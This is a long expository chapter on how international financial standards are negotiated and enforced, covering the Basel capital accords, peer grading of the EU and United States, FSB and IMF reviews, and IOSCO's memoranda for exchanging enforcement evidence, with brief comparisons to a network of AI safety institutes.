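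The committee mainly wanted to bring the weights closer to actual risk. It considered using scores from credit rating agencies such as Moody's, or the banks' own internal ratings, and eventually allowed both. With internal ratings, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. A loan to a safe company would then require less capital than a loan to a start-up, and the bank would gain less by choosing the start-up.

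The negotiations were slow because each method favoured some banks over others. Oatley, writing during the negotiations, reported that German authorities had delayed the proposals to protect advantages their banks had under the old accord. European governments complained that internal ratings would favour American banks, since few European banks used them. The committee published Basel II in June 2004, after almost six years of preparation.

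Basel II replaced the crude 1988 weights with weights that banks could influence. Suppose the small bank's model gives its company loans an average weight of 40% and its mortgages 20%. Its risk-weighted assets are then $20 million + $6 million = $26 million, and it needs only $2.1 million of capital, compared with $5.2 million under the 1988 weights. The model may be right, but a bank that underestimates its risks can lend more with the same capital, and its supervisor usually knows less about the loans than the bank does.

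Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, reported concerns that large banks had captured the committee and won a form of self-regulation, although they thought the process had become much more open. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 began, investors and others lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported, and the Basel Committee found "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. A common minimum of 8% does not mean much if different banks can calculate very different risk-weighted assets for similar loans.

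Even accurate models would have left out part of the problem because, as Rodrik notes, the danger a bank creates depends on conditions in the whole financial system. A bank may be right that it could sell its securities within a week in normal times, but it could not do so if every other bank were trying to sell at once.

Banks entered the financial crisis with too little capital, and Basel II had not made them hold enough. But Basel II was only part of the cause, since countries adopted it at different speeds and some banks were still under older rules when the crisis began. Many critics also blamed the way countries applied the standards more than the standards themselves.

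### Basel III and the output floor

The next round went much faster. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, and the committee issued the main text of Basel III in December 2010. Basel III required banks to have more capital, with more of it as ordinary shareholders' money, and to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It also introduced a leverage ratio, a minimum of capital against all assets regardless of their risk, which was close to what Volcker had proposed in 1984.

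The leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio each compensate for a weakness in the other. A bank can't improve its leverage ratio by claiming that its loans are safe. But a leverage ratio alone would give it a reason to hold more risky loans, which the risk-weighted ratio discourages by requiring more capital for them.

The committee then worked on the models for several years and in 2017 agreed on an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using them. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the committee's standard weights. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the total from the standard weights.

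For the small bank, keeping the 1988 weights as the standard to make the example simple, the calculation looks like this:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $65.0m | $5.2m |
| Bank's own model | $26.0m | $2.1m |
| Own model with the floor | $47.1m | $3.8m |

The bank can still benefit from a good model, but once it hits the floor, more optimistic estimates gain it nothing.

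Banks hold more capital now. The ratio of shareholders' capital to risk-weighted assets has risen from less than 10% in 2011 to 14.3%, according to *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, a speech by Hernández de Cos (2026), the head of the Bank for International Settlements. Lower risk weights could explain part of that rise, but he also reports that equity rose from 3.5% to 6.1% of total assets, a measure that doesn't use risk weights.

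The drawback is that the rules have grown more complex, from about 30 pages in the 1988 accord to about 1,850 in the current Basel framework. Hernández de Cos warns that excessive complexity makes it harder for supervisors, and even a bank's own managers, to oversee the bank's risks. He would like to see whether regulators can simplify the requirements without weakening them.

### What made agreement possible

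| Round | Work began | Text agreed | Time taken | When it was to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat | February 1975 | September 1975 | 7 months | As members' means allowed |
| Basel I | 1984 | July 1988 | About 4 years | End of 1992 |
| Basel II | June 1999 (first proposal) | June 2004 | 5 years | Dates varied by country |
| Basel III, main text | September 2008 | December 2010 | Just over 2 years | Mostly 2013 to 2019 |
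| Basel III, limits on models | 2011 | 2017 | About 6 years | Countries were still carrying out parts of Basel III in March 2026 |

In 1988 the committee had members from only twelve countries. Barr and Miller describe it as a "club" by design, kept small and homogeneous so that it could agree quickly. The officials also knew the subject, and they often knew one another. Some had sat on European committees that experimented with risk weights in the 1970s, so the main technique was familiar before anyone tried to make it a common standard.

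It also helped that the members were negotiating over a ratio. If one country wants 10% and another wants 7%, they can settle on a number in between, and everyone can see afterwards which banks have reached it. Members made their less visible concessions in the definition of capital and the risk weights, and banks later exploited both.

The committee works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. To make this workable, it allowed national choices, recorded dissent and gave banks more than four years to adjust. Members could also accept an imperfect rule more easily because they expected to revise it. But revision is slow when each change creates new winners and losers. Oatley thinks this is a reason to agree internationally only on broad principles and leave the details to national regulators, who can change them faster. This approach is difficult because American banks had resisted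 a purely national rule before the international agreement.

These features were not enough by themselves to produce agreement. The committee was as small in 1984, when the governors turned Volcker down, as it was in 1987, when its members agreed. Between those dates, authorities in two major financial centres had threatened to go ahead without the other members. The committee was much larger by 2010, yet it agreed on most of Basel III in about two years because the financial crisis had made delay hard to defend.

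The AI institutes' network had ten founding members, about as many as the Basel Committee had in 1988. But the network has no equivalent of the capital ratio, which regulators had been calculating in various forms for years before they agreed on a common version. If the institutes ever set a common pass mark for an evaluation, AI companies will have the same reason as banks to improve the score without reducing the risk, especially if they run the tests themselves.

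## How voluntary standards come to bind

The 1988 capital accord had no legal force, yet by 1993 the Group of Ten's international banks had met its minimum. Legislators, fellow supervisors, foreign authorities and investors can all press for compliance with a voluntary standard, though some of this pressure is much easier to ignore than the rest.

| Channel | Who acts | What it costs to ignore | Where it breaks |
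|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition into national law | Legislators and regulators at home | Penalties for a bank; no legal penalty for a country that never transposes | People who took no part in the talks rewrite the text |
| Published grades | Supervisors from other member countries | Embarrassment, and less credibility when asking others to comply | A large jurisdiction can live with a bad grade |
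| IMF and World Bank assessments | Staff of the two institutions | A critical report; for a borrower, perhaps a loan condition | Rich countries don't need the loans |
| Market access | Authorities of a large foreign market | More expensive business there, or none | Political disputes can decide the outcome |
| Market expectations | Investors and rating agencies | Higher borrowing costs for banks | Outsiders can't easily see what lies behind a ratio |

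### From a Basel text to national law

Only transposition into domestic law creates a legal duty, and the duty falls on banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies propose a rule, take comments and adopt a final version. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, usually have to pass a law together. A bank that falls short of the minimum then breaks domestic law, and its supervisor can stop it from paying dividends or, in the worst case, withdraw its licence.

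The text of a standard often changes during domestic adoption because different people take over. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*, asks why the United States and the EU sometimes fail to apply standards they themselves shaped. While regulators negotiate abroad, politicians mostly don't intervene, and large international banks lobby early and effectively. Smaller domestic banks have little influence at that stage, but they have good access to their own legislators. During domestic adoption, they can work with the companies that borrow from them to delay or change the standard.

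Talks on the Basel II accord began in 1999, but Congress held its first hearing on them only in February 2003. That November, a House committee wrote to the American regulators that Congress should review the accord before any final agreement. No law required such a review, and the regulators concluded the accord without it in June 2004. The European Parliament endorsed the proposed rules but regretted that they had come about without any democratic mandate from Parliament. America's Community Bankers, an association of small banks, had criticised the draft in 2001 without success.

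Yet the United States, the accord's main promoter, had not put Basel II into force when the financial crisis began, although the EU had. With Basel III, their positions were reversed. Quaglia points out that many people can block a rule in both jurisdictions, so the number of vetoes can't explain the reversal. The comparison also limits Slaughter's argument that networks work well because the officials who negotiate a rule also carry it out. That is roughly true of the American agencies, but EU negotiators have to hand the text to legislators.

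### How the Basel Committee grades its members

In 2012 the Basel Committee started the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), its first systematic check on whether members' rules matched the standards they had agreed to. Under the programme, the committee tracks whether members adopt each standard on time, grades how closely their rules match it, and studies whether banks in different countries calculate similar results.

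An assessment begins when the authority under review fills in a long questionnaire comparing its own rules with the Basel text. The committee then appoints a team of experts from other member countries, led by a senior supervisor and supported by the committee's secretariat. The team goes through the rules provision by provision and collects data from the country's international banks, then visits the country to question officials and hear from banks and other outsiders.

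For each gap, the team tries to estimate how much it raises banks' reported capital ratios, or might soon raise them. A loophole that no bank uses counts for less than one that adds half a percentage point to the ratio of the country's largest bank. Rules stricter than the Basel text don't offset gaps elsewhere. The authority can amend its rules until a cut-off date, and the team grades them as they stand on that date. Separate reviewers check the draft assessment before the whole committee approves it and publishes it with the authority's response.

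| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet all the minimum provisions, with no material differences |
| Largely compliant | The rules miss only minor provisions, with limited effect on stability or competition |
| Materially non-compliant | The rules miss key provisions, or differ in ways that could materially affect stability or competition |
| Non-compliant | The country has not adopted the rules, or the differences could have a severe effect |

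The team grades each part of the capital framework and then the whole.

The chance to fix a gap before the cut-off date may improve compliance more than the grade itself does. Brazil, China, Singapore and Switzerland all amended their rules during their assessments, and all were graded compliant. But the assessors grade the written rules, and a supervisor can apply a compliant rule leniently, so RCAP can't detect the quiet undercutting that worries Verdier.

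### The 2014 grades for the EU and the United States

On 5 December 2014 the committee published its assessments of the two largest jurisdictions. It graded the United States largely compliant. The worst American problem was in securitisation, where the Basel text relied on credit ratings but American law forbade regulators to use them. The formula the agencies used instead sometimes produced lower capital requirements than the Basel text did.

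The Basel Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant, the only member to score that low on the capital rules. Much of the shortfall came from two concessions. One was a discount on loans to small and medium-sized companies. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% normally requires €80,000 of capital, but EU law multiplied the requirement by 0.7619, reducing it to about €61,000. The other was an exemption for some derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A derivative loses value when the other party becomes less creditworthy, even if that party never defaults, and Basel III required banks to hold capital against such losses. The EU exempted banks' contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments.

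Both concessions fit Quaglia's account. European companies depend heavily on bank loans, every constituency has small companies, and the legislators who wrote the discount answered to those constituencies.

The EU kept both afterwards, even though they had earned it the lowest grade the committee gave any member on capital. In 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans and added another for infrastructure projects. Singapore and Switzerland responded differently partly because they are smaller, but also because a regulator or government there could amend a technical rule within months. In Brussels, the assessors were asking a parliament to reverse a concession it had made deliberately.

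The grades still had some value. Other supervisors could see from them where European ratios were overstated, and the EU faced a modest penalty because it became harder for it to complain about anyone else.

### The Financial Stability Board and the weight of leaders

Peer review in finance became more serious after political leaders took an interest. At their London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders turned the low-profile Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a stronger mandate. Zaring (2014), in *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation*, calls the FSB a "network of networks". Its members include the Basel Committee, the networks of securities and insurance regulators, the IMF and the World Bank.

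The plenary of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) decides by consensus. A country with a full set of seats sends its central bank governor, the head or deputy head of its main supervisory agency, and its deputy finance minister. Between meetings, a steering committee and several standing committees continue the FSB's work, which includes looking for weak points in the financial system, coordinating supervisors and checking whether members do what they agreed to do. The FSB writes some policy of its own, such as the 12 sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI that it set out in 2026, but Zaring thinks it mostly oversees the work of others.

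The charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) creates no legal obligations, so the FSB relies on its members' commitment to undergo reviews. In a country review, experts from other members examine how one jurisdiction has dealt with a few problems, usually ones the IMF found two or three years earlier. In a thematic review, they compare all the members on one subject, such as bankers' pay. The reviewers publish recommendations but give no overall grade. A central bank governor who has ignored the previous recommendations has to explain this to other governors in front of finance ministry officials.

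The leaders' backing also changed the older networks. Zaring describes how banking, securities and insurance regulators worked separately before the crisis, at their own pace and with little political oversight. In 2009 the G20 gave them a list of tasks, including higher capital requirements, safer derivatives trading and ways to wind up failing banks, and asked for progress reports. The Basel Committee grew from 13 member jurisdictions to 27 that year. When it agreed Basel III in 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed the text within weeks, so a finance minister who ignored it would have broken a commitment made by their own head of government.

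It is harder to say how far the leaders directed the work because, as Zaring admits, the evidence is mostly communiqués, which may reflect real agreement or only what the drafters hoped for. Leaders' attention also tends to fade after a crisis, and the FSB has no substitute for it.

### IMF and World Bank assessments

The IMF and the World Bank have examined countries' financial systems since 1999 under the Financial Sector Assessment Program. The IMF assesses rich countries by itself and developing countries jointly with the World Bank. Their staff test how banks would cope with a severe recession and often grade supervision against the Basel Committee's *Core Principles*, which describe what a competent bank supervisor should be able to do. A country can do well on these without having adopted Basel III, so the grade reflects the quality of its supervisor more than its adoption of the capital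 rule.

The programme was voluntary at first, and the United States stayed out of it for a decade. In November 2008 the G20 leaders promised that all their countries would take part, and the first assessment of the United States appeared in 2010. That year the IMF also made regular stability assessments compulsory for countries with the most important financial sectors.

The consequences of ignoring the findings depend on whether a country is borrowing from the IMF. If it is, a recommendation to strengthen bank supervision can become a condition of the loan. For a country that doesn't need to borrow, such as the United States or Germany, the IMF can only publish its criticism and repeat it in the next assessment about five years later.

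### Access to a foreign market

A country with a large market can influence regulation abroad by treating foreign firms worse if their home rules fall short. After the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden fraud by dividing its business between countries, Congress passed a law in 1991 to tighten supervision of foreign banks. To open a branch in the United States, a foreign bank now generally has to show that its home regulator supervises its worldwide business as a whole. The Basel Committee had recommended such supervision in 1983, but after the 1991 law a bank could lose business in the United States if its home regulator didn't practise it.

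The European Commission can issue an equivalence decision, which declares another country's rules equivalent to EU law for one purpose at a time. For bank capital, the decision affects how much capital European banks must hold against loans to banks in that country. With equivalence, a three-month loan of €10 million to a foreign bank might have a risk weight of 20% and require €160,000 of capital. Without it, the European bank has to treat the borrower like an ordinary company. At a risk weight of 100%, it needs €800,000 of capital and will probably charge more for the loan or lend to someone else.

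This is a stronger incentive than a grade because it affects the foreign country's own banks, which can complain to their government. But the EU judges foreign rules against its own law, which departs from the Basel text. A week after the Basel Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant, the European Commission recognised the bank rules of 17 countries and territories, including the United States, as equivalent.

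The Commission can also withdraw recognition or let it lapse, and its reasons don't have to be technical. In 2019 it let recognition of the Swiss stock exchange expire because talks on a broader agreement between Switzerland and the EU had stalled, although nobody had found a new fault in the exchange's rules. Switzerland responded by banning EU exchanges from trading most Swiss shares, and trading in them largely moved to Zurich. A regulator abroad who sees cases like this may reasonably doubt that matching the rules will be enough.

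### Investors and rating agencies

Investors can press firms to meet a standard before legislators require it. Basel III gave banks until 2019 to meet its full requirements for shareholders' capital, but all the large international banks in the Basel Committee's monitoring exercise met them by the end of 2015. Analysts had started to calculate each bank's ratio as if the final rules already applied, and banks with low ratios had to explain why. Higher national requirements and stress tests also pushed banks to comply early, so investor pressure was only part of the cause.

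In *Strong together*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, Carstens (2024) argues that common ratios are most valuable in a crisis. If investors have no figures they trust, they withdraw money from sound and unsound banks alike. A country that departs from the standard makes its banks' figures a little less trustworthy, which may harm all of them.

But investors mostly see a bank's capital ratio and not the choices behind it. They accepted the figures from banks' own models for years before 2008, then stopped believing them almost at once. They also want to know whether a bank is safe rather than whether its country's rules follow the Basel text, so a very profitable bank under slightly loose rules can usually borrow without trouble.

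### The final Basel III package

The committee finished Basel III in 2017 with the output floor and new rules on credit, trading and operational risk. Members were to start applying the package in January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all missed the later date.

| Jurisdiction | Progress | Main delays and departures |
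|---|---|---|
| United States | Agencies proposed rules in July 2023 and again in March 2026; Federal Reserve vote on final rules set for 10 December 2026 | No output floor; looser treatment of trading and securitisation |
| European Union | Most of the package has applied since January 2025 | Trading rules postponed twice, to January 2027; small-company discount and derivatives exemption kept; some relief from the floor until the end of 2032 |
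| United Kingdom | Regulator published final rules in January 2026, to start in January 2027 | Models for trading risk postponed to 2028; adjustment to offset the loss of the small-company discount |

The American case shows most clearly how an agreement can be delayed and changed before it becomes a rule. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the first attempt to write the rule in 2023. His proposal would have raised core capital requirements by 16% for the banks it covered, and a milder plan the following year would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes a "significant backlash" against the 2023 proposal, which the agencies never finalised. Michelle Bowman took over Barr's role after the change of president.

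In March 2026 the agencies proposed a new version, the second full attempt at a package by then almost ten years old (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). Federal Reserve staff estimated that the proposal and a lower surcharge for the largest banks would together cut those banks' core capital requirements by 2.4% (*Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). Barr said the lower surcharge alone would cut them by 3.8%, which implies that the Basel part would raise them by about 1.4%. Planned changes to stress tests would bring the total cut to 4.8%. Six of the seven governors supported asking for public comment, and Barr dissented.

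Barr counted more than 20 material departures in the American proposal that weakened the Basel standard. The clearest concerns trading risk, for which banks may still use their own models. Basel uses the standard method to set a minimum for the result, while the proposal would use it to set a maximum. If a bank only trades, and the standard method gives it risk-weighted assets of $100 million, a result of $60 million from its own model would be raised to $72.5 million under Basel but accepted under the proposal. If the model gave $120 million, Basel would require the bank to use that figure, while the proposal would cap it at $100 million. Barr warned that other countries might copy this and start a race to the bottom.

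Bowman, who spoke before Barr, had defended the departures as modest and in some cases unavoidable. American law forbids the use of credit ratings, for example, so the agencies need another way to recognise a safe company. The Basel text allows such countries to apply a risk weight of 65% to sound companies whose securities trade on a recognised exchange. The proposal drops the exchange requirement, so a $10 million loan to a sound private company would require $520,000 of capital instead of $800,000. Bowman also pointed out that the proposal bans internal models for credit risk, which makes American rules stricter than those abroad. Federal Reserve staff told the governors that the proposal as a whole would still be tougher than the Basel standard.

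They could both be right, since American banks may end up with more capital than the Basel text requires while American trading rules fall well below it. Under RCAP's method, the strict credit rules would not make up for the loose trading rules, so the United States could get a poor grade. That might not trouble Bowman, who told the meeting that she would question whether the United States should take part if the committee demanded "blind adherence" regardless of national differences. A network without a treaty can do little about such a threat from its most important member.

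Quaglia's account explains only part of the American case. In June 2026, banking and housing groups asked for changes to the Basel III capital rule and a start date no earlier than 2028, as Wolak (2026) reported in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*. Quaglia expects banks to form such alliances with other industries. But the largest international banks, which by Quaglia's account should have been content with what they had obtained in Basel, were among the loudest opponents of the 2023 proposal. They seem to have fought the standard at home as hard as any small bank, especially where American regulators had added to it.

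Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Board then scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

American delay spread to other countries. In January 2025 the UK regulator, which since 2023 has had a duty to consider growth and competitiveness, postponed the start of the package by a year, citing uncertainty about American plans. The European Commission postponed the trading rules because European banks compete directly with American ones in trading, and late in 2025 it consulted on softening the rules for their first three years. Canada, which had adopted the package early, paused increases to its output floor in February 2025 until further notice.

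This resembles the prisoner's dilemma over capital rules, except that each government announced what it was doing and could watch the others. Most delayed or trimmed parts of the package but kept the rest. European banks, for instance, still have to apply most of the credit rules.

### Is a minimum still a minimum?

Defenders of the Basel standard argue that it is a minimum and that national politicians have to answer for how they apply it. Carstens calls the resulting flexibility a strength, and many countries set requirements above the minimum. In 2024 he promised that members would implement the reforms "in full".

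Much of this is fair. Members adopted nearly all of the 2010 text, including the higher capital ratios that matter most, and banks are far better capitalised than in 2008. Even the weakened versions of the final package follow its general structure. A treaty might have fared no better, since legislators who object to a capital rule could also have refused to ratify a treaty containing it.

But a minimum only lets countries set stricter rules. It can't justify the European discount or the missing American floor, and Carstens himself complained that pushing for weaker national rules undermines cooperation. The record suggests that these channels can move a country most of the way to a standard its regulators already favour, but are much weaker when a large jurisdiction has openly decided, for domestic reasons, not to adopt the standard in full.

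AI institutes could copy published grading without new legal powers, for example by checking whether each member runs evaluations the way the network has agreed and publishing the results. They would first need an agreed method precise enough to grade against. Transposition, or writing the method into national rules, is harder for institutes without rules of their own, and only governments could make access to their markets depend on the method.

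## How securities regulators exchange confidential evidence through IOSCO

A bank's capital ratio is public. A regulator investigating fraud needs evidence about particular people, and foreign banks usually have to keep that secret.

Suppose someone buys shares in a Hong Kong company a week before another company announces a takeover bid for it, then sells them at a large profit. The order came from a broker in Italy, and the account belongs to a company in Jamaica. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) can make a Hong Kong broker hand over its records, but that broker may know only that an Italian firm placed the order. The SFC can't force the Italian firm to name its client, or anyone in Jamaica to reveal who owns the company there. In *Does Regulatory Cooperation Help Integrate Equity Markets?*, Silvers (2021), a former economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission,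 calls this the "Achilles' heel" of global markets and argues that a regulator can recover the powers it loses at the border only with help from its foreign counterparts.

### Why bilateral memoranda were not enough

Regulators first arranged this help through memoranda of understanding between two agencies. The SFC's *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information* lists agreements with the Isle of Man from 1992, Indonesia from 1994 and Italy from 1997, among others, but only the later IOSCO memorandum for Jamaica. With bilateral agreements alone, the SFC could have asked Italy who held the account, but if the holder was a Jamaican company, it would have had no agreement to use with Jamaica. Someone trying to hide their identity could exploit this gap by setting up the company in a country that had no agreement with the SFC.

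A group of *n* regulators needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral agreements to connect every pair. That is 190 agreements for 20 regulators and 8,515 for 131, the number that had signed IOSCO's memorandum by the time of its 2026 work plan. IOSCO (2022) described the bilateral network as complicated and cumbersome to use without a common framework.

### What a signatory must be able to hand over

The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding*, which IOSCO's members endorsed in May 2002, requires each signatory to be able to obtain bank and brokerage records that let it reconstruct a trade, including where the money came from and where it went. The signatory must also be able to identify who placed the order and who really owns or controls the company behind an account (the beneficial owner). It should be able to take witness statements too, though these can be voluntary.

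The memorandum creates no legal duty to help. A regulator can refuse a request if helping would break its own country's law, or if the request doesn't follow the memorandum. It can also refuse if the people under investigation already face criminal proceedings in its own country over the same facts, or have already received a final punishment there on the same charges. Finally, it can refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which could cover almost anything. A regulator that refuses should give its reasons and consult the one that asked. It isn't supposed to refuse because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

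Signatories also declare that no secrecy law should stop them from collecting these records or sending them abroad. This is the demanding part, because a regulator can truthfully say so only if its legislature has given it the necessary powers.

### One request from start to finish

In the takeover case, the SFC begins with IOSCO's standard form, where it describes the suspicious trades, names the law the buyer may have broken and explains how the records would help. It asks for the account-opening documents, statements and trade confirmations, and gives the period they should cover. It can also ask for precautions, such as not alerting the client. If the matter is urgent, it can make the request by telephone first and then confirm it in writing.

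The Italian regulator sends anything it already has and orders the broker to produce the rest, following Italian procedures. The records show that the Jamaican company holds the account and that a payment came from a bank in Jamaica. The SFC therefore sends a second request, this time to the Jamaican regulator, asking who owns the company. If the owner is the brother of a director of the takeover target, the SFC has a suspect who could plausibly have known about the bid.

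The SFC then asks the Jamaican regulator to question the brother. An SFC official may attend and supply questions if Jamaican law allows it. The memorandum gives private persons no rights, so the brother can't use it to block the request, though he may have rights under Jamaican law.

The SFC can use the evidence in civil or administrative proceedings, including public ones, or to help criminal prosecutors. For an unrelated purpose, such as a tax inquiry, it needs the consent of the regulator that supplied the evidence. If a court orders it to disclose the evidence, it should warn that regulator first and claim any available legal exemption. Without these rules, the Italian regulator would have good reason to hesitate before sending a client's bank records abroad.

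### Screening an applicant's powers

Other members check a regulator's legal powers before they let it sign the MoU. According to IOSCO's *MoU FAQs*, the applicant answers nine questions and attaches the relevant laws. For example, it must explain whether it can get records from a broker who should have registered but didn't, what penalty it can impose if someone refuses, and whether it can help a foreign regulator when nobody has broken the law in its own country.

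IOSCO's secretariat checks that the applicant's answers are complete, then passes them to one of seven verification teams of enforcement specialists from other members. The team questions the applicant, sometimes more than once, and shows it a draft report. A screening group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to the chairs of IOSCO's board, its emerging markets committee and the group of all signatories. The three chairs decide, and the applicant can ask the board to review their decision. Applications take several months on average.

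If the applicant fails, the screening group tells it which provisions it lacks the power to meet. The applicant can then commit to seeking the missing powers and join a list called Appendix B. The country decides how to change its law. DerivSource reported in 2010 that South Korea and Uruguay had both closed the gaps the assessors identified and moved from Appendix B to full signature.

Slaughter described American officials asking foreign agencies, one at a time, to get a law passed. Under the screening, every applicant faces a similar demand, and the regulator gets a specific list to show its legislators. But the teams check only the law. A regulator may have all the powers on the list but too few staff to use them, much as a bank supervisor may apply a compliant capital rule leniently.

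### Deadlines, a public list and penalties

By April 2005 only 26 members had signed IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding. IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee* asked the rest to sign by 1 January 2010, or at least commit to seeking the necessary powers, and made signing a condition for new members. At the deadline 64 had signed and another 46 had made the commitment, according to Mondo Visione. IOSCO's chairman declared the goal achieved, which was true only because members could meet it by making the commitment instead of signing.

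The members then asked all those on Appendix B to apply for full signature by 1 January 2013. The following month IOSCO published a list of the 30 members that had still not signed, 25 of them on Appendix B. According to the announcement, carried in Finextra's *Iosco names and shames non-signatories to MMoU on the exchange of information*, the list was also meant to encourage governments and parliaments to act. The list included Chile, Indonesia, Russia, Vietnam and Argentina, which had a seat on IOSCO's board, according to Markets Media's *Global market abuse enforcement drive ramped up as Iosco shames regulators*.

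In September 2013 IOSCO announced penalties for the 28 still outside. IOSCO (2014) gives the timetable:

| From | Penalty for members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | No new candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | Request to step down from posts they already held |
| 30 June 2014 | Suspension from policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | Suspension of voting rights |

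IOSCO also suggested that members take precautions when licensing or supervising firms linked to these countries. India already had a stricter rule. Foreigners could buy Indian shares or mutual funds only if they lived in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral one with the Indian regulator, DerivSource reported. Like the EU's equivalence decisions, this rule gave private investors a reason to complain to their own government.

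IOSCO could penalize members only by withdrawing what it had given them, and it is hard to say how much the penalties achieved. About nine members a year signed between the 2010 deadline and the publication of the list, and ten more had signed by the time of the 2014 resolution, so signing did not clearly speed up. The penalties may still have helped, because the countries that had not yet signed were probably the hardest cases.

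Some may have had little interest in signing. Bank secrecy attracts foreign money, so they could gain by differing from everyone else, as Simmons found with money laundering. Others seem to have wanted to sign but been unable to. Freshfields' *IOSCO adopts stick over carrot approach towards non-cooperative regulators* repeats a press report that strict data privacy laws were keeping out many regulators that wanted to join. A commissioner of the Philippine securities regulator, quoted in The Philippine Star's *SEC bats for easing of Bank Secrecy Law* (2016), said the obstacle there was the Bank Secrecy Law. Taking away a regulator's vote puts only indirect pressure on the parliament that would have to change such a law.

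At the end of 2024, seven ordinary members had still not signed, and six of them were on Appendix B. Mondo Visione reported in May 2026 that Belize had become the latest signatory.

### Growth and effects

| Period | Signatories | Requests or exchanges in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 8 in the first year | 56 in 2003 |
| 2005–2006 | 26 in April 2005 | 526 in 2006 |
| 2010 | 64 in January | 1,600 |
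| 2011–2013 | 93 in February 2013 | 2,090 in 2011 |
| 2021–2022 | 129 in October 2022 | 5,532 in 2021 |
| 2024 | 130 in December | 6,359 |

According to IOSCO's own figures, the number of exchanges tripled between 2011 and 2024, although the regulators that had signed the memorandum by early 2013 already represented about 95% of the world's securities markets. Much of the growth must therefore come from regulators using the memorandum more often. In 2012, for instance, they used it during the scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks had manipulated. The figures don't show how many exchanges produced useful evidence.

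Better evidence comes from comparing countries that joined at different times. Silvers (2020), in *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators*, found that the memorandum increased cross-border enforcement and lowered the cost of providing liquidity, which means standing ready to buy and sell shares. In a 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Silvers also reported that foreign companies listed in the United States showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings, and recognised losses sooner, once the American regulator could get help from their home country. The arrangement worked better in some countries than in others.

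Investors seem to have responded to the memorandum. Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, estimate that foreign investment in US-listed firms from signatory countries rose by $110 billion relative to a comparison group. Countries often had to strengthen their regulators before they could sign, so some of these effects may come from those reforms. If a country changed its law in order to qualify, the effects of that change would still be partly due to the memorandum.

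### The enhanced memorandum

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016), which opened for applications in 2017, adds powers to obtain evidence such as telephone records. Bank records may show that a director's brother bought shares, but telephone records may show that the director called him the night before. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains the limits of these powers.

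| Subject | What a signatory must be able to do | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Obtain and share auditors' working papers | Obtain them alone; a court or prosecutor may help |
| Interviews | Penalise someone who fails to attend | Penalise someone who attends but won't answer |
| Assets | Freeze them, or explain how the foreign regulator can seek a freeze | Freeze them itself |
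| Internet use | Share existing subscriber records, such as names, payments and session times | Share the content of messages held by providers |
| Telephone use | Share existing records of who called whom and when | Intercept calls, or make phone companies keep records longer |

Full signatories must also be able to share call recordings kept by the firms they regulate. Regulators without the powers over internet and telephone evidence can join a second tier.

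IOSCO eventually wants every signatory of the original memorandum to move to the enhanced one, but progress has been slow. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain brought the total to 30 in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original had more than twice as many signatories after about the same time. The enhanced memorandum has no penalty for staying out and, unlike the original, no deadline. However, the new powers are probably harder to get through a parliament, so the missing deadline may not be the main reason for the slow progress.

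### Where the exchange still fails

The original memorandum sets no time limit for a reply. Under the enhanced version, a regulator must acknowledge a request and answer any question about its progress within seven working days, but it only has to send the evidence "in a timely manner". If an account holder can move money abroad within hours, evidence that arrives six months later may be of little use.

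A signatory that stops cooperating can face a review by other members, public criticism, suspension or expulsion. In October 2024 IOSCO introduced a handbook with time limits for handling such cases. IOSCO also has to deal with laws that change after a regulator has signed. In 2019, European regulators needed a separate arrangement to keep sending names and account details to counterparts elsewhere because of European rules on personal data.

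Each regulator's powers at home also limit the help it can give. The Jamaican regulator can't send a record that nobody kept, and it can question the brother only as Jamaican law allows. If it needs a court's help, the request can move only as fast as the court does. Under the enhanced memorandum, a regulator may rely on courts and other authorities only if their help is prompt and confidential and repeated appeals can't obstruct it.

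The memorandum also gives the SFC no way to collect a fine from the brother in Jamaica, even if it proves that he broke the law. It doesn't settle which regulator should act when several want to punish the same conduct, either. *Reassessing International Cooperation* (2020), a law review article, proposes adding rules on prior notice, joint investigations and requests for another regulator to take enforcement action. These rules would help, but regulators would have to share decisions as well as documents, which is a much bigger step.

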